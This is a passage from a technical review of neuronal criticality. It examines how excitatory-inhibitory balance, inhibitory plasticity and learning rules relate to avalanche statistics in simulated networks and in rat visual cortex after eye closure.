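further spikes. Setting m to 1 gives the critical ratio:

g_c = 4 − 5/(ΓJ)

| ΓJ | Critical ratio g_c | Share of excitation that inhibition cancels |
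|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98.75% |

Carvalho and colleagues used the settings in the first row for the subsampling study described earlier. At g = 4, inhibition cancels excitation exactly and m is zero, so external input causes all the firing. A critical network of this kind therefore needs some uncancelled excitation, just enough for each spike to cause one more on average. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues nevertheless count the critical point as balanced at any ΓJ, because sustained activity is zero there, which makes the net current zero too. This is a much weaker condition than inhibition cancelling most of the excitation in an active network.

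Li and Shew found a similar separation in a network of 1,000 neurons. They varied the strength of the synapses but kept the largest eigenvalue of the synaptic matrix at 1, so that activity neither grew nor died out on average. With weak synapses and a strength ratio below about 1, avalanche sizes and durations were close to power laws, with exponents of 1.5 and 1.7. As they raised the ratio towards 4 and strengthened the synapses, large avalanches became rarer, correlations weakened and inhibition cancelled excitation more exactly. An eigenvalue of 1 is therefore not enough to identify the critical point when inhibition is strong, although it marks that point in networks of depressing excitatory synapses.

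The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons seems to matter less. *Novel Kuramoto model with inhibition dynamics modeling scale-free avalanches and synchronization* (2025) compared cultures of human neurons grown from stem cells, some purely excitatory and some with 25 per cent inhibitory neurons. In both, avalanches of intermediate size followed a power law over nearly two orders of magnitude, although the distribution fell more steeply without inhibition.

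### How inhibitory plasticity works

Inhibitory plasticity can hold a neuron near a target firing rate. Inhibition onto the neuron grows when it fires above the target and shrinks when it fires below. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, used a rule of this kind that Vogels and colleagues had studied in 2011. Each neuron has a trace, x, which jumps by 1 at every spike and decays with a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. The synapse from inhibitory neuron j to excitatory neuron i changes by

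η·(x_i − r₀) when the inhibitory neuron fires

η·x_j when the excitatory neuron fires

where η is the learning rate and r₀ is 0.6. If the two neurons fire independently, x_i averages the firing rate r_i times τ, and gains and losses cancel when

2·r_i·τ = r₀

This gives a target of 15 Hz. The synapse strengthens at 20 Hz and weakens at 10 Hz. Neurons that fire together have larger traces at each other's spikes, so synchrony also strengthens inhibition.

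The rule sets a firing rate, but the collective state depends on how quickly inhibition acts. Yang and colleagues varied the decay time of the inhibitory current between 2 and 10 milliseconds in a network of 1,000 neurons. A longer decay spreads the same amount of inhibition over a longer time. When the decay was short, inhibition promptly cancelled each surge of excitation and the network stayed asynchronous. When the decay was long, many neurons fired before inhibition took effect. This joint firing strengthened the inhibitory synapses so much that the network fell silent until background input restarted it, and the cycle repeated. At about 6 milliseconds, the neurons were only loosely synchronized and avalanche durations were closest to a power law.

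For a given decay time, the network reached the same state from any starting strength of its inhibitory synapses. The decay time is thus a control parameter that the plasticity does not adjust, like the axonal delay in Khoshkhou and Montakhab's model. The transition is also broadly the same as in that model, from asynchronous to synchronous activity rather than from silence to activity. Liang, Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *Hopf Bifurcation in Mean Field Explains Critical Avalanches*, analysed a similar network without plasticity and identified the transition as a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady average firing rate becomes unstable and the rate begins to oscillate.

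### Avalanches alongside asynchronous spiking

Stepp and colleagues simulated 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons whose synapses all had short-term plasticity and STDP. Excitatory STDP depended on firing order and favoured weakening. Inhibitory STDP did not depend on the order; it strengthened a synapse if its two neurons fired within 10 milliseconds of each other and otherwise weakened it slightly. After they stimulated 20 neurons for 15 milliseconds, the network stayed active for the full 900 simulated seconds without further input or any random elements. Neurons fired about 32 times per second on average.

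Correlations between pairs of neurons were centred on zero. Stepp and colleagues measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between a neuron's spikes divided by their mean. It equals 1 for completely random firing. In their results, it was slightly below 1 when they excluded intervals shorter than 10 milliseconds and about 2.5 when they included them, because neurons often fired in rapid bursts.

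In Stepp and colleagues' simulation, excitatory and inhibitory currents balanced after 0.7 seconds, but avalanche sizes approached a power law with exponent 3/2 only after 200 to 300 seconds. The evidence for criticality is moderate. They traced avalanches through the synaptic connections, so they did not need to find silent gaps in continuous activity. However, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to avalanches in an eighth of the neurons, and did not test whether the avalanche-size cutoff grew with network size.

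They then disturbed the network in two ways. First, they added a single spike and compared the result with an otherwise identical simulation. The difference grew exponentially for about 40 milliseconds, until the two activity patterns differed about as much as two random ones. At the transition between order and chaos that Bornholdt and Rohlf studied, a small difference would neither die out nor grow exponentially. By that measure, this network is chaotic, even though its avalanches look critical.

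In the other test, Stepp and colleagues made some of the excitatory neurons fire at 300 Hz in ten half-second pulses, and repeated this twice at intervals of 100 seconds. The network became supercritical during the pulses, with too many large avalanches, and afterwards returned to an exponent of about 1.56. The pulses left lasting changes mainly in the excitatory synapses, while the inhibitory ones tended to recover. They take this as a sign that such a network could learn and still return to criticality, but they did not test it on a learning task.

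Inhibitory plasticity was essential for this. After it was switched off at 300 seconds, the exponent drifted away from 3/2 and network-wide bursts became common, yet the currents stayed nearly balanced and the branching ratio stayed near 1. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a network can be balanced without being critical. It also means inhibitory plasticity had not given the synapses strengths that would keep the network critical without it, although excitatory plasticity kept running and may have caused the drift.

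The network's self-tuning also relied on an earlier search over eight hyperparameters. Stepp and colleagues first selected settings that gave lasting activity at low firing rates, then kept those whose networks passed their three tests of criticality. They argue that the hyperparameters are tuned only once, after which the network handles disturbances by itself. It still did so when 1 per cent noise was added to the hyperparameters, but this is little evidence of how common such networks are among all possible settings.

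### Balance from quasicritical self-organization

Girardi-Schappo and colleagues tried to produce balance and near-criticality with the same local adaptation. Without adaptation and with ΓJ = 10, their network's critical point requires g = 3.5 and an external input equal to the threshold, while their example of asynchronous irregular firing has g = 4.3 and an input 20 per cent above the threshold. They therefore added one mechanism for each quantity. Inhibitory synapses undergo the short-term depression described earlier, with a loss u per spike, a resting strength A and a recovery time τ. A neuron's threshold rises by the fraction u when the neuron fires and then decays over the same time τ. They chose to adapt inhibitory synapses partly because recordings from rats that had lost vision suggested a role for inhibition.

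With u = 0.1 and τ = 100 milliseconds, g averaged 3.59 and the ratio of input to threshold averaged 1.02. The network fluctuated around the critical point, where this ratio is 1, and the net current was about a tenth of either the excitatory or the inhibitory current. Individual neurons fired irregularly and seemingly independently. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues conclude that avalanches and asynchronous irregular firing are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

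The averaged equations show how much of this depends on the settings. The threshold stops changing when

ρ = 1/(uτ)

which means that 10 per cent of the neurons fire in each millisecond. At that level of activity, inhibitory synapses settle at half their resting strength, so

g = A/(2J)

The critical ratio does not appear in this formula. With J = 10, the chosen A of 73.5 gives g = 3.68, close to the simulated value, while an A of 100 would give 5. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues admit that the two mechanisms add five hyperparameters but describe the dependence on them as weak, a kind of "gross tuning". Depressing the inhibitory synapses makes an active network more excitable, which on its own is positive feedback, but the rising thresholds restrain the activity.

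Girardi-Schappo, Galera and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in a follow-up, *A unified theory of E/I synaptic balance, quasicritical neuronal avalanches*, that the earlier study had not tested whether the irregular activity contained power-law avalanches. They report that the adaptive network shows balance, irregular firing and power-law avalanches together if recovery takes hundreds to a few thousand milliseconds. The network is always slightly supercritical, so the power laws hold only over a limited range. They also defined avalanches by thresholding activity, which can itself produce power laws.

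The claim that currents balance at any ratio of synaptic strengths is weaker than it sounds. Longer recovery lowers the activity ρ, which shrinks the excitatory and inhibitory currents as well as the difference between them. So a small net current does not show that one current cancels most of the other.

### Drifting representations

Yang and colleagues used their network with inhibitory plasticity to study representational drift, the gradual change in which neurons respond to a given stimulus. They reanalysed recordings from the visual cortex of 78 mice that watched the same 30-second film in three sessions. In one example mouse, nearly half of the neurons active during a given clip changed between sessions. But clips that evoked similar responses in one session tended to do so in another. The correlation between these patterns of similarity was about 0.4 and hardly depended on how many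 days separated the sessions.

The model reproduced both findings. Yang and colleagues let the network settle near criticality, saved its synapses at ten different times to represent recording sessions, and presented the same set of input patterns to each saved network. As a control, they replaced every synaptic change with a random one from the same distribution. With these random changes, the responses kept drifting further apart, and the network became slightly subcritical.

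This control removes both the homeostatic feedback and the criticality, so it cannot show which of them limits the drift. Feedback is the simpler explanation, because it corrects inhibition that moves too far from the level needed for the target rate, whereas random changes accumulate.

Varying the decay time of inhibition is a better test because the plasticity rule stays the same. A decoder trained on responses from several sessions identified the inputs most accurately when the decay time was about 6 milliseconds, where the network was closest to critical and the synapses changed least. Yang and colleagues conclude that self-organized criticality makes representations more reliable. The result supports a link between the two, but the decay time also affects synchrony and the timing of inhibition, which could influence decoding directly. Yang and colleagues propose using drugs or visual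 deprivation to push a real cortex away from criticality and then measuring the drift.

### Rivals or descriptions at different scales

Nearly uncorrelated pairs of neurons are compatible with large collective fluctuations. If N similar neurons have an average pairwise correlation of c, the variance of their total activity exceeds that of independent neurons by a factor of

1 + (N − 1)·c

For 10,000 neurons with a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the variance of total activity is about 101 times what it would be if the neurons were independent, so the fluctuations are about ten times as large. A recording of a few pairs could easily miss such a correlation. Irregular firing by single neurons is even weaker evidence against criticality. In *Synaptic shot-noise triggers fast and slow global oscillations in balanced neural networks* (2025), the coefficient of variation stayed above 0.75 over a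 wide range of settings, whether the network was asynchronous or oscillating. Liang and colleagues also found irregular spiking alongside critical avalanches in recordings of mouse cortical tissue.

A whole network, however, cannot be asynchronous and critical at the same time. If correlations shrink in proportion to 1/N, the factor above stays bounded as the network grows, and the large fluctuations of a critical network cannot develop. *The excitatory-inhibitory branching process* (Corral López, Buendía and Muñoz, 2022) finds that adding inhibitory units to a branching process creates a separate asynchronous phase between silence and saturation, whose properties differ markedly from those of the usual critical state. A network could still move between the two states, as Li and Shew suggest the cortex does.

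Excitatory and inhibitory currents can balance in both critical and non-critical networks, and models disagree about how close balance lies to criticality. *Influence of inhibitory synapses on the criticality of excitable neuronal networks* (2020) describes a state that is both critical and balanced, whereas in *Critical behaviour at the onset of synchronization in a neuronal model* (2020) the critical line hardly touches the line of balance. According to *Impact of heavy-tailed synaptic strength distributions on self-sustained activity in networks* (2026), a network with a few very strong synapses can have a critical point where the average synaptic strength is exactly zero, but reaching it also requires the right spread of strengths. Plasticity might provide the balance, but a separate mechanism would have to set the spread. Balanced currents in a neuron are therefore little evidence for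 or against criticality without a measurement of how the whole population fluctuates.

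## Simulations of networks that learn

Stepp and colleagues left open whether a self-tuned network can learn and still return to criticality. There is reason to doubt that it can, because learning and criticality require different connection strengths. Hebbian learning stores an activity pattern by strengthening the connections between the neurons that are active in it. If these connections become strong enough, the pattern becomes an attractor, meaning that any activity resembling it turns into it and stays there. A stored pattern of 30 neurons should then favour avalanches of about 30 neurons, whereas a critical network has no typical avalanche size.

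### Storing patterns near criticality

*Critical dynamics in associative memory networks* (Uhlig, Levina and colleagues, 2013) examined this conflict in a network of 300 integrate-and-fire neurons. Each stored pattern had 30 active neurons, and the connection between two neurons was stronger the more patterns they shared. To test recall, Uhlig and colleagues swapped one active and one inactive neuron in a pattern and checked whether the network corrected the error. They always scaled the connections so that their average strength equaled the value at which a uniform network is critical.

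| Patterns stored | Recall | Connections in use | Largest eigenvalue above critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Almost perfect | 19% | 43% |
| 33 | About one error per pattern | 28% | 27% |
| 39 | No better than the altered pattern | 32% | 23% |
| 180 | Poor | 83% | 5% |

The recall results come from the simulations, and the last two columns are estimates from the learning rule. Avalanche sizes came close to a power law only at about 180 patterns or more, well above the number at which recall failed. Uhlig and colleagues explain that with fewer patterns, too many connections have zero strength.

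The eigenvalues suggest a related cause, which is that neurons that belong to more patterns than others have strong connections to each other. If avalanches spread as a branching process, the largest eigenvalue is about 1 + 9/M times the average coupling for M patterns, so a network with the right average can still be well above its critical point. Weakening all the synapses by the same factor would correct this. It would not affect the recall test, because the test uses whichever threshold gives the best recall, and that threshold would fall in proportion to the synaptic strengths. Uhlig and colleagues kept the average fixed, so their simulations do not test this simpler remedy.

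They instead alternated between two phases. In the learning phase, synapses moved in small steps towards the strengths that are best for memory, until recall was good enough. In the other phase, one of two mechanisms brought the network back to a power law. The first, which they call homeostatic, changes the synapses at the start of each avalanche:

J_ij → J_ij + ε·(1 − ℓ − 1/√N)

Here ε is a learning rate and ℓ is the number of neurons that fire in the avalanche's second step. With 300 neurons, the rule's target is for the first spike to trigger an average of 0.94 further spikes, so it directly targets the critical branching ratio. The second mechanism was short-term depression.

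With both mechanisms, the alternation could end in a network that was critical and still recalled its patterns. Under the homeostatic rule, such networks recalled more than 90 per cent of their patterns with less than one error on average, but recall failed at a lower load than in a pure memory network. With depression, recall failed at about 39 patterns, the same limit as without any return to criticality. The memories survived because learning had changed the synapses' resting strengths, while depression changed only their current store of transmitter. The limit for networks that are both critical and able to recall their patterns must be somewhat lower, since Uhlig and colleagues required recall to improve on the altered pattern by a set margin.

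Pure memory networks still recalled patterns best. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the return to criticality makes the connections in each direction between two neurons unequal, whereas this type of memory works best when they are equal.

The study shows that suitable synapses exist, but not that a network could develop them by itself. An external procedure recorded a million avalanches at a time, tested recall and controlled when to switch phases. The recall test was a single update with its own threshold, separate from the spiking activity that produced the avalanches. During those avalanches, activity never came close to a stored pattern. Uhlig and colleagues expect that an input resembling a pattern would confine activity to that pattern, so the network would not be critical during recall.

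Dasgupta (2014), in *Cognitive Aging as Interplay between Hebbian Learning and Criticality*, proposed that a lifetime of learning gradually destroys criticality and that this explains some of the mental decline in old age. Uhlig and colleagues consider this premature, partly because their model loses its memory suddenly when it reaches full capacity, which is unrealistic.

### Replaying stored sequences

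Stored patterns can produce avalanches instead of disrupting them, as in the model from *Neural Avalanches at the Critical Point between Replay and Non-Replay* (Scarpetta and de Candia, 2013). A rule based on STDP set the connections in advance to store two sequences of spikes, and the connections then stayed fixed. Background noise could start a replay of either sequence. The order parameter was the similarity between the network's activity and a stored sequence.

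Most of the neurons shared one firing threshold, which served as the control parameter. In a network of 3,000 neurons, one sequence repeated indefinitely at a threshold of 2.7, while no recognizable replay occurred at high thresholds. At 3.0, the network replayed fragments of both sequences, and the fragments varied widely in length. Avalanche sizes and durations at this threshold followed power laws with exponents of 1.55 and 1.63, and average size grew as duration to the power 1.14. These values satisfy the scaling relation, since (1.63 − 1)/(1.55 − 1) is about 1.15. The similarity to the stored sequences also fluctuated most at this threshold, and the peak in these fluctuations was higher in larger networks.

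This makes a good case for a phase transition in the model, but Scarpetta and de Candia chose the threshold by hand and stored only two sequences. In a follow-up, *Alternation of up and down states at a dynamical phase-transition* (2014), the network again had fixed connections, and its regime depended on connection strength and noise. The transition may not always be continuous. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) describes a network whose firing rate jumps from almost zero to an average of 13 Hz when replay begins.

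### Learning logic rules

de Arcangelis and Herrmann (2010), in *Learning as a phenomenon occurring in a critical state*, trained networks to compute simple logical rules. One was exclusive or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They stimulated the input neurons, let the avalanche run to its end and counted the output as 1 if a chosen output neuron had fired. If the answer was wrong, they changed every synapse that had carried the signal by

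±α/d

where d is the number of steps to the output neuron and α is the learning strength. The synapses became stronger if the output neuron had wrongly stayed silent and weaker if it had wrongly fired.

After up to a million repetitions, all the networks could learn OR, about 80 per cent learned AND or XOR, and about half learned a random rule with three inputs. Slower learning worked slightly better. The success rate scaled as α^(−0.05), so learning ten times more slowly raised it by about 12 per cent but took ten times as long.

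Networks of this type had avalanche exponents of about 1.5 for size and 2.2 for duration. However, de Arcangelis and Herrmann did not report whether the exponents stayed the same after learning, and they did not compare critical networks with subcritical and supercritical ones. They only supposed that these other networks would learn less well, because a subcritical network would rarely activate the output neuron and a supercritical one would rarely leave it silent. They also raised all the potentials whenever an avalanche failed to reach the output, to help the signal get there.

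Later, *Critical neural networks with short and long term plasticity* (Michiels van Kessenich, Luković and colleagues, 2017) combined depression with long-term learning and reported realistic avalanche statistics and a network that could learn XOR. *Spatial features of synaptic adaptation affecting learning performance* found that an intermediate average synaptic strength was best for a task with up to 15 logical functions of four inputs. Weak synapses do not carry the signal to the output, and very strong ones make the output neuron fire for every input. This is a good reason to avoid both extremes, but avoiding them does not require avalanches of all sizes. Testing whether criticality helps would mean varying a network's distance from the critical point and measuring its performance, as researchers have done on the analog chip BrainScaleS-2.

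### A network designed for learning

Del Papa and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by looking for signs of criticality in a network that one of them had earlier helped to develop for learning sequences. Del Papa, Priesemann and Triesch (2017), in *Criticality meets learning*, simulated such a self-organizing recurrent network with 200 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons. In each time step, which corresponds to 10 to 20 milliseconds, a neuron either fires or stays silent. Five plasticity rules operate together:

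- STDP changes the synapse between two excitatory neurons by a fixed amount if they fire one step apart.
- Inhibitory STDP weakens an inhibitory synapse that successfully silences its target and strengthens one that fails to do so.
- Synaptic normalization keeps the total strength of each neuron's incoming synapses constant.
- Structural plasticity occasionally adds a weak new synapse, and synapses that fall to zero disappear.
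- Intrinsic plasticity adjusts each excitatory neuron's threshold so that it fires in 10 per cent of time steps on average.

Driven only by noise, the network settled after about two million steps. Avalanche sizes then followed a power law with an exponent of 1.28 over about two orders of magnitude, and durations followed one with an exponent of 1.45 over about one order of magnitude. The power laws covered a wider range in larger networks. Randomly wired networks without plasticity showed no power laws. When Del Papa and colleagues froze all five rules after the network had settled, the distributions stayed almost the same, apart from some additional large avalanches. The network thus passes the switch-off test of Zeraati and colleagues, at least for its avalanche statistics.

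However, the network's avalanches do not satisfy the scaling relation. The exponents for avalanche size and duration imply that average size should grow as duration to the power 1.6, but the measured exponent was 1.3. Because the neurons were almost never all silent, Del Papa and colleagues defined avalanches as periods when activity exceeded half its average, and the exponents changed with this threshold. They state that their results do not prove that the network is critical.

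The power laws also depended on noise, which none of the five rules regulates. They appeared at a noise variance of 0.05. At 0.005, most bursts were short and the network occasionally fell silent, and at 5 the neurons fired almost independently. Noise is therefore a control parameter that the experimenter sets, much like external input in the model of Zierenberg and colleagues.

Del Papa and colleagues then gave the network "letters" as input, each of which made a particular group of neurons fire. When the letters came in random order, the power laws became flatter for the first 10 steps and later returned. When the letters formed repeating sequences, the power laws did not appear, although the distributions became smoother for longer sequences.

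A separate output layer, trained to predict the next letter from the network's activity, was right at least 88 per cent of the time for random sequences of up to 100 letters. In a task that required counting repeated letters, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent without noise. Adding the noise that produced power laws lowered accuracy, especially for long sequences.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The performance tests began after 50,000 steps, long before a network without input would have settled. Del Papa and colleagues also give the noise level as a variance of 0.05 in the first experiments but a standard deviation of 0.05 in the learning tasks, which may be a slip. If both figures are correct, the noise variance in the learning tasks was 20 times lower, too low for power laws even without input, so the weak noise rather than the structured input may explain their absence.

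A move away from criticality during learning need not be a failure. *Critical Dynamics Mediate Learning of New Distributed Memory Representations in Neuronal Networks* (Skilling, Ognjanovski et al., 2019) proposes that a network acquires a new memory near the critical point, where it is most susceptible to change, and becomes subcritical as the memory stabilizes. It reports supporting evidence from recordings of the rodent hippocampus during the consolidation of a fear memory. Living cultures seem to behave differently, since *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* reports that they came closer to criticality while engaged in a task.

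### Critical drift

The conflict would be less severe if a network could change its connections without leaving the critical state. In principle it has plenty of room to do so. Suppose a network consists of two groups of neurons, A and B, and each spike triggers the following average numbers of spikes:

| Connection | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
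| B to A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In Network 1, two spikes in each group lead on average to two spikes in each group. In Network 2, three spikes in A and one in B lead to three in A and one in B. Both networks are critical, with a largest eigenvalue of 1, even though their connections differ. A fully connected network of 1,000 neurons has 999,000 synapses, and criticality imposes only one condition on them. Physicists call the set of all critical settings the critical manifold.

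Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki (2022), in *Critical Drift in a Neuro-Inspired Adaptive Network*, showed that a network can move along this manifold. They simulated 100,000 neurons with the rewiring rule of Droste and colleagues, in which firing neurons lose incoming links and new links form at random. The largest eigenvalue soon settled near its critical value, but the average number of links per neuron kept rising slowly long after that.

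The rise occurs because the rule removes links from firing neurons, which tend to be the links that carry the most activity. Losing one of these reduces the network's excitability more than adding a random link increases it, so the network has to gain more links than it loses to stay critical. The rise ends once the most active links are gone and the two effects are equal.

Sormunen and colleagues checked that the network stayed critical by stopping the rewiring at several moments and adding or removing random links in copies of the network. The largest avalanches that eventually died out should peak in size and duration at the critical point. Before the drift, reaching this peak took a large change in the number of links. During the drift, the network was already at the peak, while the peak moved to higher numbers of links.

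This shows that criticality does not require one particular wiring, but the network did not store or learn anything. The rewiring rule determined the direction of the drift, which eventually stopped. A learning rule would change whichever synapses the task required, and many of these changes would push the network off the manifold. Another mechanism would then have to bring it back without erasing what it had learned. Sormunen and colleagues suggest that a second plasticity rule could keep the drift going, but they did not simulate one.

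Uhlig and colleagues showed that such a correction is possible in memory networks. It reduced storage when it changed the same quantity that held the memories, but did so much less when it left the resting strengths unchanged. Critical drift could therefore reconcile criticality with stored memories, but it does not keep the activity critical while the network recalls a memory or processes a structured input.

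### Local regulation in deep networks

In the August 2026 preprint *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel applied a homeostatic rule to the kind of network used in machine learning. Their networks had nine hidden layers of 1,000 or 1,600 units. The units took continuous values instead of firing spikes, and signals passed through the layers only once, from input to output.

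They define a unit's activity, a, as the standard deviation of its value across a batch of images, so a unit that responds identically to every image has zero activity. The threshold T is the average activity of the input layer. The rule changes the strength of randomly chosen incoming connections by a fixed step c:

|w| → |w| + c if a < T

|w| → |w| − c if a ≥ T

Vock and Meisel use two measures of criticality. The first, which they call a branching parameter, is the ratio of average activity in the output layer to that in the input layer. The second is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly small differences in the input grow from layer to layer. At criticality, the branching parameter should be 1 and the exponent should be 0. In a network with ten layers of connections, an exponent of 0.1 means that the most strongly amplified difference grows 2.7-fold by the time it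 reaches the output, while an exponent of −0.1 means that it shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size.

They started networks with connections between 0.25 and 2 times a reference strength and applied only the homeostatic rule. All the networks approached a ratio of 1, a Lyapunov exponent of 0 and the same average connection strength. The ratio is almost guaranteed by the rule, because if every unit's activity moves towards that of the input layer, the output layer's activity must approach it too. The Lyapunov exponent is better evidence because the rule does not target it directly. The rule is also less local than it seems, since every unit's update depends on the average activity of the input layer.

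The transition here is between order and chaos, as in Bornholdt and Rohlf's networks, rather than between activity that dies out and activity that grows, as in avalanche models. The Lyapunov exponent measures whether the responses to two slightly different inputs become more or less alike. These differences can grow while activity stays at a constant level, as they did in Stepp and colleagues' chaotic network. Vock and Meisel did not measure avalanches, and their networks have no ongoing activity that could die out or sustain itself. *Nonlinear Dynamics Analysis of a Self-Organizing Recurrent Neural Network* also uses a Lyapunov exponent to measure chaos, in the type of network that Del Papa and colleagues tested for avalanches.

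Vock and Meisel then trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images. They used gradient descent, which adjusts the connections to reduce classification errors. Some networks were trained with gradient descent alone, and in others each step was followed by the homeostatic rule with one of five values of c. Gradient descent alone gradually made the networks supercritical, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Larger values of c kept the exponent closer to 0 but lowered accuracy, which was highest without the homeostatic rule. The two kinds of update tended to change the connections in partly opposing directions.

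These comparisons show that the homeostatic rule impairs learning in this setting, but they do not show that criticality does. The rule changes connections without regard to the task, so it could lower accuracy even if the critical state were useful. Vock and Meisel report that they improved learning in earlier work by including criticality in the training objective, which requires measuring a property of the whole network. They suggest adding a task-performance signal to the local rule, but have not yet tested this.

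## Recordings from animals after lost vision and during sleep

The simulated networks regulate themselves because they were built with a plasticity rule that does so. To test whether living cortex regulates its distance from the critical point, experimenters have to disturb the cortex and see whether it returns to its earlier distance. Closing one eye is a convenient way to do this because it removes much of the normal input to part of the visual cortex for days without damaging the cortex. If firing-rate homeostasis works as Zierenberg and colleagues modelled it, the loss of input should eventually bring the cortex closer to criticality.

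Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical circuit dynamics are homeostatically tuned to criticality in vivo*, recorded the spikes of single neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days. At first, the networks stayed close to criticality by their measure, in both light and darkness. Closing one eye disrupted this state almost immediately, but the networks returned to it over about 48 hours, while the eye was still closed.

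### The deviation from criticality coefficient

To follow a network over days, Ma and colleagues needed a single number for each block of recording. They based it on the scaling relation, which predicts the growth exponent γ from the size exponent α and the duration exponent β. The deviation from criticality coefficient (DCC) is the gap between this prediction and the measured γ:

DCC = |γ − (β − 1) / (α − 1)|

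Exponents from activity already described give these values:

| Activity | α | β | Predicted γ | Measured γ | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Anaesthetized rats (Carvalho and colleagues) | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Self-organizing recurrent network (Del Papa and colleagues) | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.3 | 0.31 |

Small errors in the exponents have large effects on the coefficient. If the size exponent in the second row were 1.50 instead of 1.54, the coefficient would triple to 0.16. The coefficient also depends on the analysis settings, as detailed in *Brain tunes itself to criticallity*, a forum thread that reproduces part of the study's methods. Ma and colleagues counted the active neurons in 40-millisecond bins and defined an avalanche as a period when the count stayed above its 35th percentile. For one four-hour block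 from an undisturbed animal, the coefficient was 0.0995. With other bin widths between 30 and 500 milliseconds and thresholds between the 25th and 45th percentiles, it ranged from 0.0057 to 0.2358. Ma and colleagues describe their results as robust across these settings. This can be true of changes over time even if the absolute values are not comparable between studies.

The threshold is another reason not to read a low coefficient as proof of criticality. If avalanche size includes all the activity between two threshold crossings, an avalanche that barely exceeds the threshold has a size nearly proportional to its duration. If all avalanches were like this, sizes and durations would have the same exponent, γ would be 1, and the coefficient would be zero whether or not the network was critical. Real avalanches rise further above the threshold, so this is only a limiting case. Sipling and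 colleagues' objection, that any scale-invariant system satisfies the relation, also applies here. *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, a review of such tools, cites Destexhe and Touboul for the view that there is no clear evidence that the relation is necessary or sufficient for criticality in the brain.

Besides calculating the coefficient, Ma and colleagues estimated the branching ratio with Wilting and Priesemann's method, which tolerates subsampling. They also tested for shape collapse, in which the average rise and fall of activity during short and long avalanches follows the same curve after rescaling. These checks matter partly because the coefficient is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether a network is subcritical or supercritical.

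### The order of events after eye closure

The coefficient rose soon after the eye closed, while firing rates were still normal. Excitatory neurons reached their lowest rates at about 37 hours. The coefficient had returned close to baseline by about 48 hours, but firing rates did not recover until about 84 hours. The rates therefore fell and recovered more than 30 hours after the corresponding changes in the coefficient. Ma and colleagues interpret the early rise in the coefficient as a shift to the subcritical side.

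This order of events also makes it less likely that the change in the coefficient was an artefact of lower firing rates. When neurons fire less, a 40-millisecond bin contains fewer spikes, which can change avalanche statistics by itself. But the coefficient rose before the rates fell and recovered while they were still low.

The formula for a homeostatic network, r = h/(1 − m), predicts a different sequence. Suppose neurons fire at their target rate of 1 Hz and receive an external input of 0.05 Hz, so that m is 0.95. If closing the eye halves the input, the rate should immediately drop to 0.5 Hz while m stays the same. Homeostasis should then strengthen the synapses until m reaches 0.975 and the rate returns to 1 Hz, so the network should never become more subcritical than it was at the start.

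The early recordings are even harder to reconcile with the formula. If the rate stays at 1 Hz while m falls from 0.95 to 0.9, the external input must have doubled, which would be unexpected after closing an eye. So either something other than the average strength of excitation changed, or the avalanche statistics did not reflect m.

The second possibility matters because the formula assumes that external spikes arrive independently. Closing the eyelid blurs the image and may change the timing of spikes from the thalamus more than their number. The neurons would then lose a shared signal, which would change the avalanche statistics even if m stayed the same. Two results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The rats' networks stayed near criticality in the dark, when the eyes supply no images. In mice, *Neocortical activity is stimulus- and scale-invariant* reports that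 average avalanche size grew as a power of duration under three different stimulus conditions. Neither result rules out an effect of the unusual input that reaches the cortex through a closed lid.

### Inhibition and its rivals

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss and return of criticality to inhibition. They simulated networks in which they could separately change the firing-rate homeostasis of excitatory and inhibitory neurons when the deprivation began. They concluded that inhibitory plasticity and the wiring of inhibitory neurons establish criticality among excitatory neurons.

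Inhibition is a plausible candidate because small changes in it can have large effects. In the balanced network of Girardi-Schappo and colleagues with ΓJ = 10, raising the ratio of inhibitory to excitatory strength by about 3 per cent, from its critical value of 3.5 to 3.6, lowers m from 1 to 0.8. *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality* (Gautam, Hoang and colleagues, 2015) reports that altering inhibitory transmission in anaesthetized rats moved the cortex along a continuum between weakly correlated activity with small fluctuations and strongly correlated activity with large ones.

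Iurilli, Olcese and Medini (2013) report in *Preserved Excitatory-Inhibitory Balance of Cortical Synaptic Inputs following Deprived Eye Stimulation* that, from early in deprivation, excitation from the thalamus weakens and the layer 4 inhibitory synapses onto pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, grow stronger. These changes would push the network towards a subcritical state, as Ma and colleagues propose.

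However, Richter and Gjorgjieva report in *A circuit mechanism for independent modulation of excitatory and inhibitory firing rates* that inhibitory neurons fire less after one day of deprivation, a day before excitatory neurons do. Reduced inhibitory firing could offset the lost excitation, which would explain why excitatory rates stay normal at first. But it should also raise m, whereas stronger inhibitory synapses lower it. Perhaps the synapses change first and make the network subcritical, and the fall in inhibitory firing then helps it recover. That sequence would fit the recordings, but it combines results from different experiments, and nobody has measured all of these changes and the branching ratio in the same animals.

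A single ratio of excitation to inhibition also doesn't fully describe the circuit. Richter and Gjorgjieva found that their model needed at least two types of inhibitory neuron to reproduce the separate changes in firing rates. *Sensory experience inversely regulates feedforward and feedback excitation-inhibition ratio* reports that experience changes the ratio in opposite directions for signals arriving in the cortex and signals circulating within it.

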